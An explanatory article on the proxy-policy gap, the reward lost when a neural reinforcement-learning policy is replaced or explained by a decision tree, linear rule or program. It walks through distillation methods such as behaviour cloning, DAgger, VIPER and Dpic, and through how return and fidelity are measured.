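# The proxy-policy gap and the cost of replacing a neural policy with an interpretable one

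## What is a proxy policy, and why replace a neural network with one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For about a decade, the agent's decision rule has usually been a neural network, and such agents have reached human level at Atari games and superhuman level at Go. But the network consists of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. A proxy policy is a simpler decision rule, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula, that engineers fit to the network's behaviour. They may run it instead of the network or use it to explain the network. The proxy may earn less reward than the network, and the proxy-policy gap is the difference.

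### The cart-pole

A standard exercise in the field can make this precise. A pole swings freely on a hinge attached to a cart, the cart runs along a frictionless track, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the reference page for the task in a widely used library of test environments, lists four numbers that the agent observes at every time step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Together they make up the state. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* gives an example that rounds to (0.012, −0.010, 0.023, 0.015). Here the cart is just right of centre and drifting left, while the pole leans a little over one degree to the right and is tipping further.

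The agent can push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and it earns one point of reward for every step. An episode, or one complete attempt, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from upright, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. An older version stops at 200 steps, which is why some papers report scores out of 200. A wrong push doesn't reduce the reward immediately, because the pole is still up. The agent loses the remaining points later, when the pole passes 12 degrees and the episode ends.

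A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The return is the total reward that a policy collects over an episode, so a perfect episode of cart-pole has a return of 500. Because each of the four starting numbers takes a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, the same policy can do well in one episode and badly in the next. Researchers therefore compare policies by expected return, the average over all the episodes a policy might meet. They write it

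J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where π stands for the policy, r₁ to r_T are the rewards at steps 1 to T, and E denotes the average. Many papers also shrink rewards that lie further in the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. This changes the numbers and leaves the idea as it was.

### Why a neural policy is hard to read and to verify

A neural policy passes the state through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function and sends the result to the next layer. The last layer scores the actions. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) used what they call a standard network, with two layers of 64 units. For cart-pole, which has four inputs and two outputs, even a small network like this has 4,610 adjustable numbers. No single number represents a rule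 such as "push left when the pole leans left", because each weight's effect depends on the other weights and, through the non-linear functions, on the state. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) argues that thousands of parameters and non-linear interactions make it infeasible to interpret the network as a whole.

Neural networks are also hard to verify. To verify a policy is to prove a statement about every state in some region, such as that the pole never falls from any permitted starting position. Test runs cannot prove this, because the region contains infinitely many states. A decision tree divides the states into a limited number of blocks and assigns one action to each, so a program that solves systems of inequalities can work through the blocks. A network does not provide a similarly short list of blocks. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*,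 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) judged proofs about deep networks to be very slow at best, so they trained a tree to copy the network and proved things about the tree. Their judgement may be out of date, and comparisons of proof times may also partly reflect differences in the software used to check each kind of policy.

Another motive is legal. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include information relevant to explaining its output. A short set of rules is an obvious starting point for a developer who must provide that information, though the article does not require a decision tree.

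### What the simpler policies look like

The trained network is usually called the teacher and the simpler policy the student, and training the student on the teacher's outputs is called distillation. Distillation methods differ considerably, but the students come in a few forms.

The smallest useful decision tree has three nodes, one for a test and two for actions. It might test whether the pole's angular velocity is above zero, then push right if it is and left if it is not. Bastani and colleagues extracted a three-node tree from a network that had learned to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, and the tree earned the full 200 points, as the network had. Vos and Verwer give a slightly larger tree for the ordinary task, with four paths from top to bottom. It pushes left if the pole leans left and is turning left, and right if the pole leans right and is turning right. If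 the pole leans one way and turns the other, the tree keeps pushing towards the side the pole is on. They trained this tree directly on reward, with no teacher, so it is not a student, but a distilled tree has the same form.

Trees lose this clarity as they grow. Vos and Verwer show a tree trained with a limit of 32 leaves (the end points that hold the actions) on a harder version of the task, in which the pole starts out hanging below the cart and the agent must swing it up. They concede that the tree may be too large to interpret completely, but parts of it are still readable. When the cart is far to the left, the tree sends it back to the right unless the pole is about to fall to the left, and another branch does the reverse when the cart is far to the right.

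A linear rule replaces the questions with a single weighted sum. For the cart-pole it might read: push right if

w₁ · position + w₂ · velocity + w₃ · angle + w₄ · angular velocity > b

and push left otherwise. The whole policy is then five numbers, and the sign of each weight shows which way that measurement tips the decision. Richer formulas add further terms, such as products of the measurements. *SINDy-RL* (2024) reports a formula of this type with at most 55 coefficients, fitted to a network of 4,674 parameters on a swing-up task. That is a large reduction, although 55 coefficients are still more than most people could keep in mind at once.

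An oblique tree combines the two forms. An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time, so each of its boundaries runs parallel to one of the axes of the state space. Where the right boundary is slanted, the tree has to approximate it by a staircase, at a cost of one split for each step. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of measurements against a threshold,

w · x ≤ τ

where x is the list of measurements, w the list of weights and τ the threshold. The test "angle plus half the angular velocity is at most zero" takes account both of where the pole is and of where it is heading, and it does so in one split. The price, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) observes, is that each split becomes harder to read, above all when many of the weights differ from zero. So a count of nodes can flatter an oblique tree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count parameters instead, and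 prune features that contribute little. They also put a linear formula at each leaf, because their students have to produce continuous actions (how hard to push, say) and a fixed action per leaf would be too coarse.

Short programs are the loosest category. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that produces trees as programs and keeps them readable by limiting each test to at most two measurements. Lists of if-then rules also belong here. One list for the cart-pole, in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), includes the rule "push left if the cart's velocity is between 0.43 and 1.29" and defaults to pushing left when no rule applies. An accompanying questionnaire asked people to work out the action for a given state and to judge whether the rules treated left and right alike. Being able to do both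 tasks is a fair working definition of being able to read a policy.

All of these forms are interpretable only if people can understand the measurements they use. A tree that splits on the brightness of pixel 4,012 is no easier to understand than a network. Vos and Verwer chose environments with understandable measurements for this reason. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree quantities such as the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, though its teacher worked from the screen image. The choice of measurements also limits what a student can do. In the submarine game Seaquest, a policy whose inputs leave out the oxygen gauge cannot learn to surface for air.

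### The gap

With a teacher and a student acting in the same environment, the definition is a subtraction:

proxy-policy gap = J(teacher) − J(student)

If the network balances the pole for 500 steps on average and the tree for 480, the gap is 20 points. To measure it, researchers run each policy for many episodes and subtract the averages. Bastani and colleagues did this on a larger problem, a simulated running robot called half-cheetah. The network scored 4,189 and the tree 4,014, a gap of 175, or about 4 per cent. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, so a small gap doesn't mean that a person can read the tree.

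The gap can also be negative. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), the student did much better than its teacher at landing a spacecraft in the LunarLander task, possibly because the teacher had overfitted and the simpler policy generalised better. A gap of zero does not mean the student performs well, because the gap compares it only with its own teacher. Vos and Verwer include a task called Navigation3D, in which the agent crosses a grid of cells that may make it vanish. One kind of network learned nothing on this task, and both it and the tree distilled from it scored zero, while a network trained by another method scored 53.

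"Proxy-policy gap" is a descriptive name that no paper appears to have coined, but the quantity is familiar from imitation learning, the study of how to train a policy from an expert's behaviour. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, define the "imitation gap" as exactly this difference, with the expert as the teacher. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) calls it the "policy value gap", *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) calls it the "sub-optimality gap", and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses both "imitation gap" and "performance gap". Vos and Verwer use the looser term "cost of interpretability" when they compare small trees with networks.

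Papers express the gap in different ways. Bastani and colleagues define J as a cost, the negative of the return, so their gap is J(student) − J(teacher). Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report a ratio of returns, which should be close to 1. In imitation learning the learner typically does not know the reward, but an engineer who distils a network usually has the reward function and a simulator, and so can measure how much return the student loses.

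### Replacement and explanation

An engineer who deploys the student in place of the network should judge it by its own behaviour, meaning the return it earns and the states it gets into. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) argues that someone who wants a readable agent should be "passionately disinterested" in resemblance to the network for its own sake, and may discard the network once the readable policy performs well enough. The tree that Bastani and colleagues verified is also a replacement policy in this sense, because a proof about the tree protects people only if the tree is the policy that runs.

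When the student serves as an explanation, the network keeps acting and the student describes it. A student that outperformed the network by acting differently would be a poor description. Researchers therefore judge the student by its fidelity, the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which student and teacher choose the same action. For continuous actions, they measure how far apart the two actions are. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues take a trained network as given, look for a small set of rules whose actions stay close to the network's, and report that closeness separately from the return.

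Some work falls between the two. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) say they want the linear policy most similar to the expert, especially in the actions that the return depends on, rather than the best linear policy. Their example is financial trading, where most of the profit comes at a few moments of large price movement, and for most of the day it hardly matters whether the policy buys. A linear student cannot copy everything the network does, so it should give priority to matching the network's actions at those moments.

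The gap measures how much reward is lost by letting the student act, while fidelity measures how far the student's choices can be taken as a guide to the teacher's. Suppose a network holds the cart near the centre of the track while its student lets the cart wander almost to the edge, and both keep the pole up for all 500 steps. The gap is zero, but anyone who read the student to learn how the network steers would be misled. A student can also agree with the network in nearly every state and drop the pole in one of the few where they differ.

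## How is a neural policy turned into a simpler one?

Most methods treat distillation as supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with correct answers. Here the answers are the teacher's actions, which can be found for any state by running the network once. The methods differ mainly in which states they use as examples and how heavily they count each mistake.

### Behaviour cloning

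The plainest method is behaviour cloning. Engineers let the teacher act for many episodes, record each state it reaches together with the action it takes, and fit the student to these pairs. Writing π* for the teacher and π for the student, they look for the student that minimises

Σ 1[π(s) ≠ π*(s)]

where the sum runs over the recorded states, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they agree. Every disagreement counts the same.

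*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distils the neural policies of a team of communicating agents into decision trees, one per agent, using 100,000 state-action pairs that the policies produced over 1,000 episodes. The trees use 50 measurements, such as the distance to the nearest target. Each tree had about 1,800 tests in total when any path from top to bottom was limited to 15 tests, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20.

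Cloning needs only a recording. Once the engineers have one, they can do without both the simulator and the network.

### Fitting the tree

The 2026 paper fits its trees with CART (classification and regression trees), a procedure from 1984, and so do Bastani and colleagues. CART starts with all the examples in one group. It tries each measurement with each useful threshold, and calculates how mixed the actions would be in the two groups that the split would create. The usual score is the Gini impurity,

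1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of each action in a group. A group in which every example has the same action scores 0. CART keeps the split with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size, and then repeats the search inside each new group. It stops when the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit, and each leaf receives the commonest action among its examples. For continuous actions, a regression tree puts an average at each leaf and scores a split by how much the actions within each group vary.

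*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains why choosing the split that leaves the fewest mistakes works badly. In an invented set of 100 examples, 80 are labelled "right" and 20 "left". One possible split puts 50 "right" examples in one group, and 30 "right" and 20 "left" in the other. The tree would still predict "right" for both groups, so it makes 20 mistakes both before and after the split. If every available split is like this, they all tie and the choice is arbitrary. The Gini impurity does reflect the progress, falling from 0.32 to 0.24.

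CART never goes back to change a split. It can pass over a test that achieves little alone but would make an excellent second test possible, so the finished tree may not be the best of its size. Engineers often prune the tree afterwards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* describes pruning in small steps, so that a reader can compare consecutive trees and see which branches the performance depended on.

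### DAgger

A cloned student learns only from states that the teacher reaches. When the student acts, a small error can take it to a state unlike any of these. It has no examples to follow there, so further errors become more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recorded play did not show what to do when Mario stood right against one. The cloned student often got stuck in that position. More recordings of the expert didn't help, since they contained more of the same jumps.

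Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins by training a first student through cloning. The student then acts for some episodes while the program records the states it reaches and labels each one with the action the teacher would have taken. The program adds these examples to the old ones and fits a new student to the whole collection. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the student that does best in validation. If an early cart-pole tree lets the cart drift to the end of the track, the next round's data will include states near there, each labelled with the teacher's push.

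Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. The student was a linear rule that set the steering from a small image of the track, and a human player supplied the correct steering. With cloning, the number of falls per lap did not improve with more laps of training data. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

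A variant of DAgger lets the expert make some of the moves during data collection. In the Mario game, Ross and colleagues halved the expert's share of the moves each round. Mario then travelled 3,030 units on average, slightly farther than the 2,980 he travelled when the student made all the moves after the first round. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. They suggest that the early students filled the data with near-identical examples of Mario stuck in one place, and that an occasional expert move freed him.

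A network can easily label thousands of states, which would be tedious for a human expert. Finding somewhere for a half-trained student to act is harder. A simulator is enough, but the early rounds could be dangerous on a physical machine.

DAgger has a guarantee, but only for some kinds of student. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a problem in online learning. In each round the learner picks a student and then incurs a loss, which is that student's disagreement with the teacher on the states it reached. The learner has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the single best student it could have picked with hindsight. At least one of the students must then do nearly as well on its own states as the best student in hindsight did on the collected data. Refitting to all the data has this no-regret property if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it forms a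 bowl with one lowest point when plotted against the student's parameters, as it can for a linear rule with a squared-error loss. Each new batch of data then moves the lowest point less as the collection grows.

A decision tree doesn't have a bowl-shaped loss, because its parameters include the choice of which measurement to test at each node. There is no tree halfway between one that tests the pole's angle first and one that tests the cart's position first. A few new examples can change the top split and everything below it. CART may also fail to find the best tree for the data it already has. Bastani and colleagues state that no online learning algorithm provides the required guarantee for trees, so they use DAgger's loop as a heuristic. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the loop produces a good tree.

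### VIPER

DAgger corrects which states the student learns from, but in its basic form it still counts all disagreements equally. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction) to give more weight to the expensive ones. It relies on two quantities that many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate anyway. V(s) is the return that the teacher will collect from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the return from s if the agent takes action a now and the teacher chooses every action after that. VIPER gives each state the weight

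w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where the minimum is over the available actions. This is the most reward that a single wrong action in s can cost. It is close to zero where the choice hardly matters, and large in a critical state. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty data set, and use the teacher as the first acting policy.
2. Run the acting policy for M episodes, and record every state it reaches together with the teacher's action there.
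3. Add these pairs to the data set.
4. Draw a new data set at random from the whole collection, picking each pair with probability proportional to w(s).
5. Fit a tree to the new data set with CART, and make this tree the acting policy.
6. After N rounds of steps 2 to 5, return the tree that did best in validation.

Step 4 is the one added to DAgger. On average, it has the same effect as multiplying the loss in each state by w(s), and it lets engineers use CART unchanged.

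The following values for three cart-pole states are invented. Suppose the data set contains 100 examples of each.

| State | V(s) | Lowest Q(s,a) | w(s) | Share of draws | Expected copies in 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pole upright, cart central | 400 | 398 | 2 | 1% | 3 |
| B: pole leaning slightly | 400 | 382 | 18 | 9% | 27 |
| C: pole at 11 degrees and still tipping | 190 | 10 | 180 | 90% | 270 |

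Suppose the size limit is so tight that a tree can match the teacher either in A and B or in C, but not in all three. On the original data, the tree that is right in A and B makes 100 mistakes and the tree that is right in C makes 200. A method that counts mistakes will choose the first tree, which drops the pole. On the resampled data, the same two trees make about 270 and 30 mistakes, so the method will choose the second.

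The weights are accurate only if the estimates of V and Q are. Some teachers have no Q-function because their training adjusted the action probabilities directly. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to an action. The weight is then large where the teacher gives some action a very low probability. This substitute is sensible if the teacher is most confident where mistakes are most harmful, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

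The original result for VIPER comes from Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The teacher network scored a perfect 21. Bastani and colleagues trained trees of various depths with VIPER and with ordinary DAgger, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

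To score 20, DAgger needed about 27 times as many nodes as VIPER, and to score 21, about ten times as many. Bastani and colleagues say this is "likely" because VIPER is more accurate in critical states. This is plausible, since the weighting is the difference between the two methods, but the comparison covers only one game and one teacher. VIPER's tree also grew sixfold between scores of 20 and 21, to 769 nodes. It contains 384 tests, which is still a lot to read.

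VIPER is now a common baseline, but its trees do not always perform as well as their teacher. In *DiPRL* (2026), they matched the teacher on cart-pole but did worse on two other tasks, scoring 164 against the teacher's 283 on LunarLander and 0.55 against 0.97 on DoorKey. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT, a later method that divides the states among several trees, beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward.

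The weight needs to change when several agents act together, because the harm from one agent's mistake depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) averages the loss from an agent's worst action over the actions that the other agents might take. It also grows all the agents' trees together, one level at a time, and discards examples in which too few of the trees are likely to choose correctly, because one agent's correct action may achieve little if its teammates choose wrongly. With trees at most six levels deep, the agents coordinated better on three simulated tasks than with VIPER applied to each agent separately.

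### Objectives other than agreement

VIPER still uses CART to fit a tree to the teacher's actions, and a mistake in a given state has the same weight whichever wrong action the tree picks. Suppose a state has three actions with Q-values of 100, 99 and 0. The tree would lose little by picking the second action instead of the first, but VIPER gives that mistake a weight of 100, the same as for picking the third.

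Li and colleagues replace the count of disagreements with the advantage,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

which is 0 for the teacher's own action and negative for a worse one. In the example, the second action costs 1 and the third costs 100. Their method, Dpic, chooses each split in the tree to reduce the total cost −A(s, π(s)). If the total covered the states that the student reaches, it would measure the proxy-policy gap itself. But Li and colleagues wanted to work from a fixed recording, so they add up the cost over the teacher's states. This is a good approximation only if the tree is large enough to stay close to the teacher's path. For smaller trees they add a penalty for disagreement, and minimise

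Σ ( −A(s, π(s)) + α · 1[π(s) ≠ π*(s)] )

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Li and colleagues' cart-pole results show why the penalty matters. With a limit of 3 nodes, trees trained on advantage alone scored 17.8 out of 200, against 175.7 for behaviour cloning. At 7 nodes they scored 112.5, cloning scored 167.8, and the version with the penalty scored 194.0. At 31 nodes advantage alone was best, with 199.2 against cloning's 190.0. Across three tasks and six tree sizes, some version of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of 18 settings. This count favours Dpic, because any of its four versions could have the highest return, and because Li and colleagues chose α by looking at the returns.

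Li and colleagues also compared Dpic with VIPER on Pong, limiting the trees to a size of 80. The returns were similar, but Dpic's tree reached states much closer to the teacher's. The distance between the tree's and the teacher's state distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.0871 for Dpic and 0.3445 for VIPER. They point out that VIPER's later rounds add states that the teacher might never reach, and that these states help to shape the tree. This is useful preparation for a tree that will replace the network, but it means that a tree meant to explain the network uses splits on situations the network never reaches. When they ran VIPER on the teacher's states alone, its tree resembled the teacher about as closely as Dpic's did, but its score fell to −7.6.

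Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, studied students that learn by many small adjustments, as neural networks do. In student-driven distillation, the student acts, and each adjustment brings its action probabilities closer to the teacher's in the states it has just reached. This is similar to DAgger, but without the growing collection of old examples. On 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, student-driven distillation recovered the teacher's full return in about a third as many steps as distillation on the teacher's states. The students were tables with a separate entry for each state, so they could copy the teacher exactly, which a small tree cannot do.

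Czarnecki and colleagues also found a flaw in the student-driven update. It changes the student's actions without accounting for the different states they lead to. They prove that the student still converges to the teacher when its policy is a table. But they construct a case in which the student oscillates forever once training also rewards it for its score in the environment. The case depends on a student that cannot tell apart two states that the teacher can, which is true of any small tree. They recommend using the probability that the teacher would assign to the student's whole path as the objective instead, so that each update accounts for where an action leads as well as whether the teacher would choose it.

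In another of their experiments, they corrupted the teacher's preferred action in a quarter of states. Students that copied this teacher faithfully ended with 2 to 4 points. Adding the environment's reward to the training raised the score to about 6.5. Copying the teacher only in states where its expected return was higher than the student's raised it to about 7, the uncorrupted teacher's level.

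Dispoto and colleagues use the advantage to train linear students with a method called EXPLAIN. The student computes a weighted sum of the measurements for each action and turns these sums into probabilities. EXPLAIN maximises the student's expected advantage on the teacher's states, minus a penalty for the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities. They derive both terms from a lower bound on the student's return relative to the teacher's. EXPLAIN collects the teacher's episodes once and does not query the teacher again.

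Dispoto and colleagues tested EXPLAIN on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, several of which apply nearly the same force. Cloning penalises the student for choosing a different action from this group, even though their advantages are about the same. With recordings of 3, 5 and 10 episodes, EXPLAIN had a higher and steadier average return than cloning alone, but they show the returns only as curves and do not give the size of the improvement. On a second task, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, cloning did just as well. Small errors matter little there, so there is less to gain from knowing which ones lower the return most.

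Dispoto and colleagues' third test was the financial trading problem, with a teacher built from boosted decision trees instead of a neural network. The linear student's weights reduce to a single comparison. It buys when the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeds the volume of sell orders, and sells short when it is smaller. Dispoto and colleagues note that this rule is profitable only because their simulation charges no transaction costs.

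## How are reward loss, fidelity and interpretability measured?

The trading rule fits on one line. Whether it is a good substitute for its teacher depends on how much return it loses, how often it makes the same choice as the teacher, and how much easier it is to follow. Researchers measure each of these in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which student looks best.

### Return

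The raw gap, J(teacher) − J(student), is in the task's reward units, so researchers have to rescale it to compare tasks. A gap of ten points is about a quarter of the full score range in Pong but negligible for the half-cheetah robot, whose teacher scored in the thousands.

The simplest way is to report the student's return as a percentage of the teacher's:

100 × J(student) / J(teacher)

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports students' returns as percentages of their teachers' returns, for trees and regression formulas distilled from networks that play two Atari games and LunarLander. On LunarLander, where a crash can make the return negative, the linear-regression students of three teachers trained with different algorithms scored −258.1, −598.8 and −1,471.0 per cent. Much of the last figure's size may come from a small denominator, since dividing by a teacher's return that is close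 to zero turns ordinary differences into very large percentages. That teacher was one of the two weaker ones, and another of its students reached 198.4 per cent of its return.

When the teacher's return is negative, a worse student earns a higher percentage of it. In MountainCar, a car has to rock its way out of a valley, and the agent loses one point for every step until the car reaches the top or 200 steps have passed. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues trained a network that averaged −154.05 on this task (*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). A student that never got out of the valley would score −200, or 130 per cent of the teacher's return.

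A normalised score avoids this by measuring both policies from the same floor, the return of a policy that picks actions at random:

normalised score = (J(student) − J(random)) / (J(teacher) − J(random))

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) combines results from different tasks with a scale where 0 means the student does no better than chance and 1 means it matches the teacher.

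A student's percentage of the teacher's return can differ widely from its normalised score. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 180 points per episode for staying switched on and up to 20 more for delivering parcels. A random policy scores 180, the teacher 200 and the student 184. The student has 92 per cent of the teacher's return, but its normalised score is only 0.2, because it gains 4 points over random play and the teacher gains 20. Removing the automatic 180 points would leave the task, the normalised score and the raw gap unchanged, but the percentage would drop to 20. In tasks where random play scores below zero, the percentage instead understates the student's performance. If random play scores −200, the teacher 200 and the student 100, the percentage is 50 and the normalised score is 0.75.

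Like the raw gap, a normalised score can look perfect when the teacher is bad. Many papers therefore add a fixed pass mark, a return above which they call the task "solved". Kohler and colleagues set it at 490 for the cart-pole and 200 for LunarLander. For Atari games they use the teacher's score or a human score, whichever is lower. They also lowered some marks they found too strict, such as the usual 3,800 for Hopper, a one-legged robot. They chose 2,000 because one of the available teachers scored only 2,200. Whether a student "solves" Hopper therefore depends partly on their judgement. Such lists also need checking. Theirs gives 90 for MountainCar, where no policy can score above zero, and −110 for a version with continuous actions, so the two values are probably swapped.

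The measured reward loss also depends on whether researchers add up the game's own points or a modified reward. Qian and colleagues run their Atari games through a standard wrapper that replaces every reward with −1, 0 or 1 to make training more stable. If the test returns also come from this wrapper, a pellet and a ghost count equally in Ms. Pac-Man, and a student may keep a different percentage of the teacher's return than of the teacher's actual game score.

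### Noise and selection

All these figures are computed from averages over a limited number of episodes. If a policy's returns have a standard deviation of 100, the average over n episodes has a standard error of 100/√n, which is about 32 points for 10 episodes and 10 points for 100. The gap is the difference between two such averages. With 100 episodes for each policy, its standard error is about 14 points, so a measured gap of 20 could easily be due to chance. Starting both policies from the same states usually reduces this noise.

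Dahlin and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes and reported average reward with a 95 per cent confidence interval. Their MountainCar teacher averaged −154.05 ± 0.79. Some of their students were soft trees, in which each test gives a probability of branching right instead of a yes or no. The best soft tree averaged slightly less than the teacher, but the two intervals overlapped, so the difference may be noise.

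The average also doesn't show how much returns vary between episodes. A cart-pole tree that averages 380 might drop the pole at around step 380 every time, or it might balance for the full 500 steps in three episodes out of four and drop the pole after 20 steps in the fourth. An engineer would want to know which tree they had, but the raw gap is the same for both.

Some papers report the interquartile mean instead of the ordinary mean. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. Kohler and colleagues trained roughly 40,000 students (35,000 on simple control tasks, 5,000 on simulated robots and 400 on Atari games). They averaged each student's return over 100 episodes, then took interquartile means across students so that a few failed training runs would not dominate the comparison between methods. The interquartile mean is reasonable for comparing methods,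 but it is a poor summary of the episodes of a single policy that someone plans to deploy, because it can exclude the failures. The second cart-pole tree above has an interquartile mean of 500 because all the episodes in which the pole fell are in the discarded lowest quarter.

Choosing the best of many students also biases its measured reward upward. If 50 trees are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 10 points, the highest average will be about 22 points above the true value by luck alone. Kohler and colleagues avoid this bias by selecting the best student of each kind and then averaging its reward over 100 new episodes. VIPER needs the same precaution, since it returns the tree that did best in validation.

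### Fidelity

Dahlin and colleagues trace the use of the word fidelity to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle of ways to extract rules from neural networks. There it meant the probability that the rules and the network give the same answer. For policies the usual formula is

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π(s) = π*(s)]

where S is a set of test states, |S| is the number of states in it, and the sum runs over all of them. Dahlin and colleagues call the same quantity policy accuracy.

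High agreement can be trivial. One of Qian and colleagues' teachers took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man, so the tree distilled from it was a single leaf that agreed with it in every state. The problem is harder to notice when the teacher's actions vary. If a teacher pushes left in 80 per cent of states, a student that always pushes left has a fidelity of 80 per cent. A reported fidelity therefore means little unless the share of the teacher's most common action is reported too.

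Top-k agreement is a looser measure, which accepts any of the k actions that the teacher rates highest:

F_k = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π(s) is among the teacher's k best actions in s]

Top-k agreement depends on the order of the actions, not on the reward at stake. In the earlier example of a state with Q-values of 100, 99 and 0, choosing the second action is a mismatch for k = 1 and a match for k = 2. It would still be a match for k = 2 if the values were 100, 5 and 0, although the second action would then be worth 95 points less than the first. On the cart-pole, which has only two actions, top-2 agreement is always 100 per cent.

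Another approach compares what the actions lead to. Dahlin and colleagues place the agent in each of m test states, let the teacher play on from there, and record the return as V_teacher(s). They do the same with the student, and compute

error = √[ (1/m) Σ (V_teacher(s) − V_student(s))² ] / max |V_student(s)|

The measure is a normalised root-mean-square error between the student's and teacher's value functions. A student can disagree with the teacher in many states and still have a small error if the disagreements don't affect the return. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so a student that beats the teacher by 20 points from every test state has the same average squared difference as one that loses by 20.

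On MountainCar, Dahlin and colleagues measured agreement and value error. They recorded 1,500 episodes of the teacher and balanced the data so that each of the three actions appeared equally often, which left 167,085 examples. They then used behaviour cloning to train ordinary trees, which they call hard trees, and soft trees, with depths from 2 to 9. They measured agreement on a grid of 10,000 states (100 positions by 100 velocities). Value error requires running a whole episode from each test state, so they measured it on a coarser grid of 400 states.

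The hard trees agreed with the teacher more as they grew deeper, and from depth 7 they matched or slightly exceeded its return. Yet their value error also rose slightly with depth. Dahlin and colleagues concluded that agreement predicted performance better than value error in this task. They did not explain why value error rose, but there are at least two possible reasons. First, any improvement on the teacher counts as error. Second, real episodes start with the car at rest in a narrow stretch of the valley, so only a handful of the 400 grid points are near a real starting state. A deep tree could therefore do well in real episodes and differ from the teacher mainly where no episode begins.

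By contrast, the soft trees' agreement peaked at depth 5 and then declined. Dahlin and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting.

### The choice of test states

A student's fidelity can vary widely depending on where the test states come from. The table shows an invented cart-pole student that copies its teacher well near the centre of the track and badly near the edge.

| Part of the state space | Agreement there | Share of teacher's states | Share of student's states | Share of grid |
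|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart central, pole nearly upright | 99% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Cart central, pole leaning | 90% | 9% | 20% | 30% |
| Cart near the edge | 40% | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall fidelity** | | **97.6%** | **85.4%** | **66.8%** |

Fidelity can be measured on states from the teacher's runs when the student serves as an explanation of the teacher. If the student will replace the teacher, the states the student itself reaches matter more, and an engineer can collect them and label them with the teacher's actions, as DAgger does. Fidelity measured on a grid of states doesn't depend on which states either policy visits, but it gives equal weight to states that may never occur.

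A grid can also leave out states that occur often. For the cart-pole, Dahlin and colleagues used a grid of 10,000 states, with ten values of each measurement. Position and angle covered their full permitted ranges, but both velocities stayed between −0.05 and 0.05. Dahlin and colleagues warn that the grid probably extends beyond the states a good policy encounters, and that this may be why neither fidelity measure tracked the soft trees' returns. The velocity ranges, however, are too narrow. The rule list quoted earlier for this task has a rule for cart velocities between 0.43 and 1.29, so a moving cart can easily leave the grid.

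Grids become impossible as the number of measurements grows. In a racing game whose state is a 96-by-96-pixel image, Dahlin and colleagues instead held back a tenth of the teacher's recorded frames and measured agreement on those. Trees at least 16 levels deep matched the teacher almost perfectly on each of three tracks and also matched its score. But the car started from the same point in every episode and the split was random, so many held-back frames must have closely resembled training frames. The test therefore shows that the trees learned the recorded laps, but not what they would do after a skid that the teacher never had.

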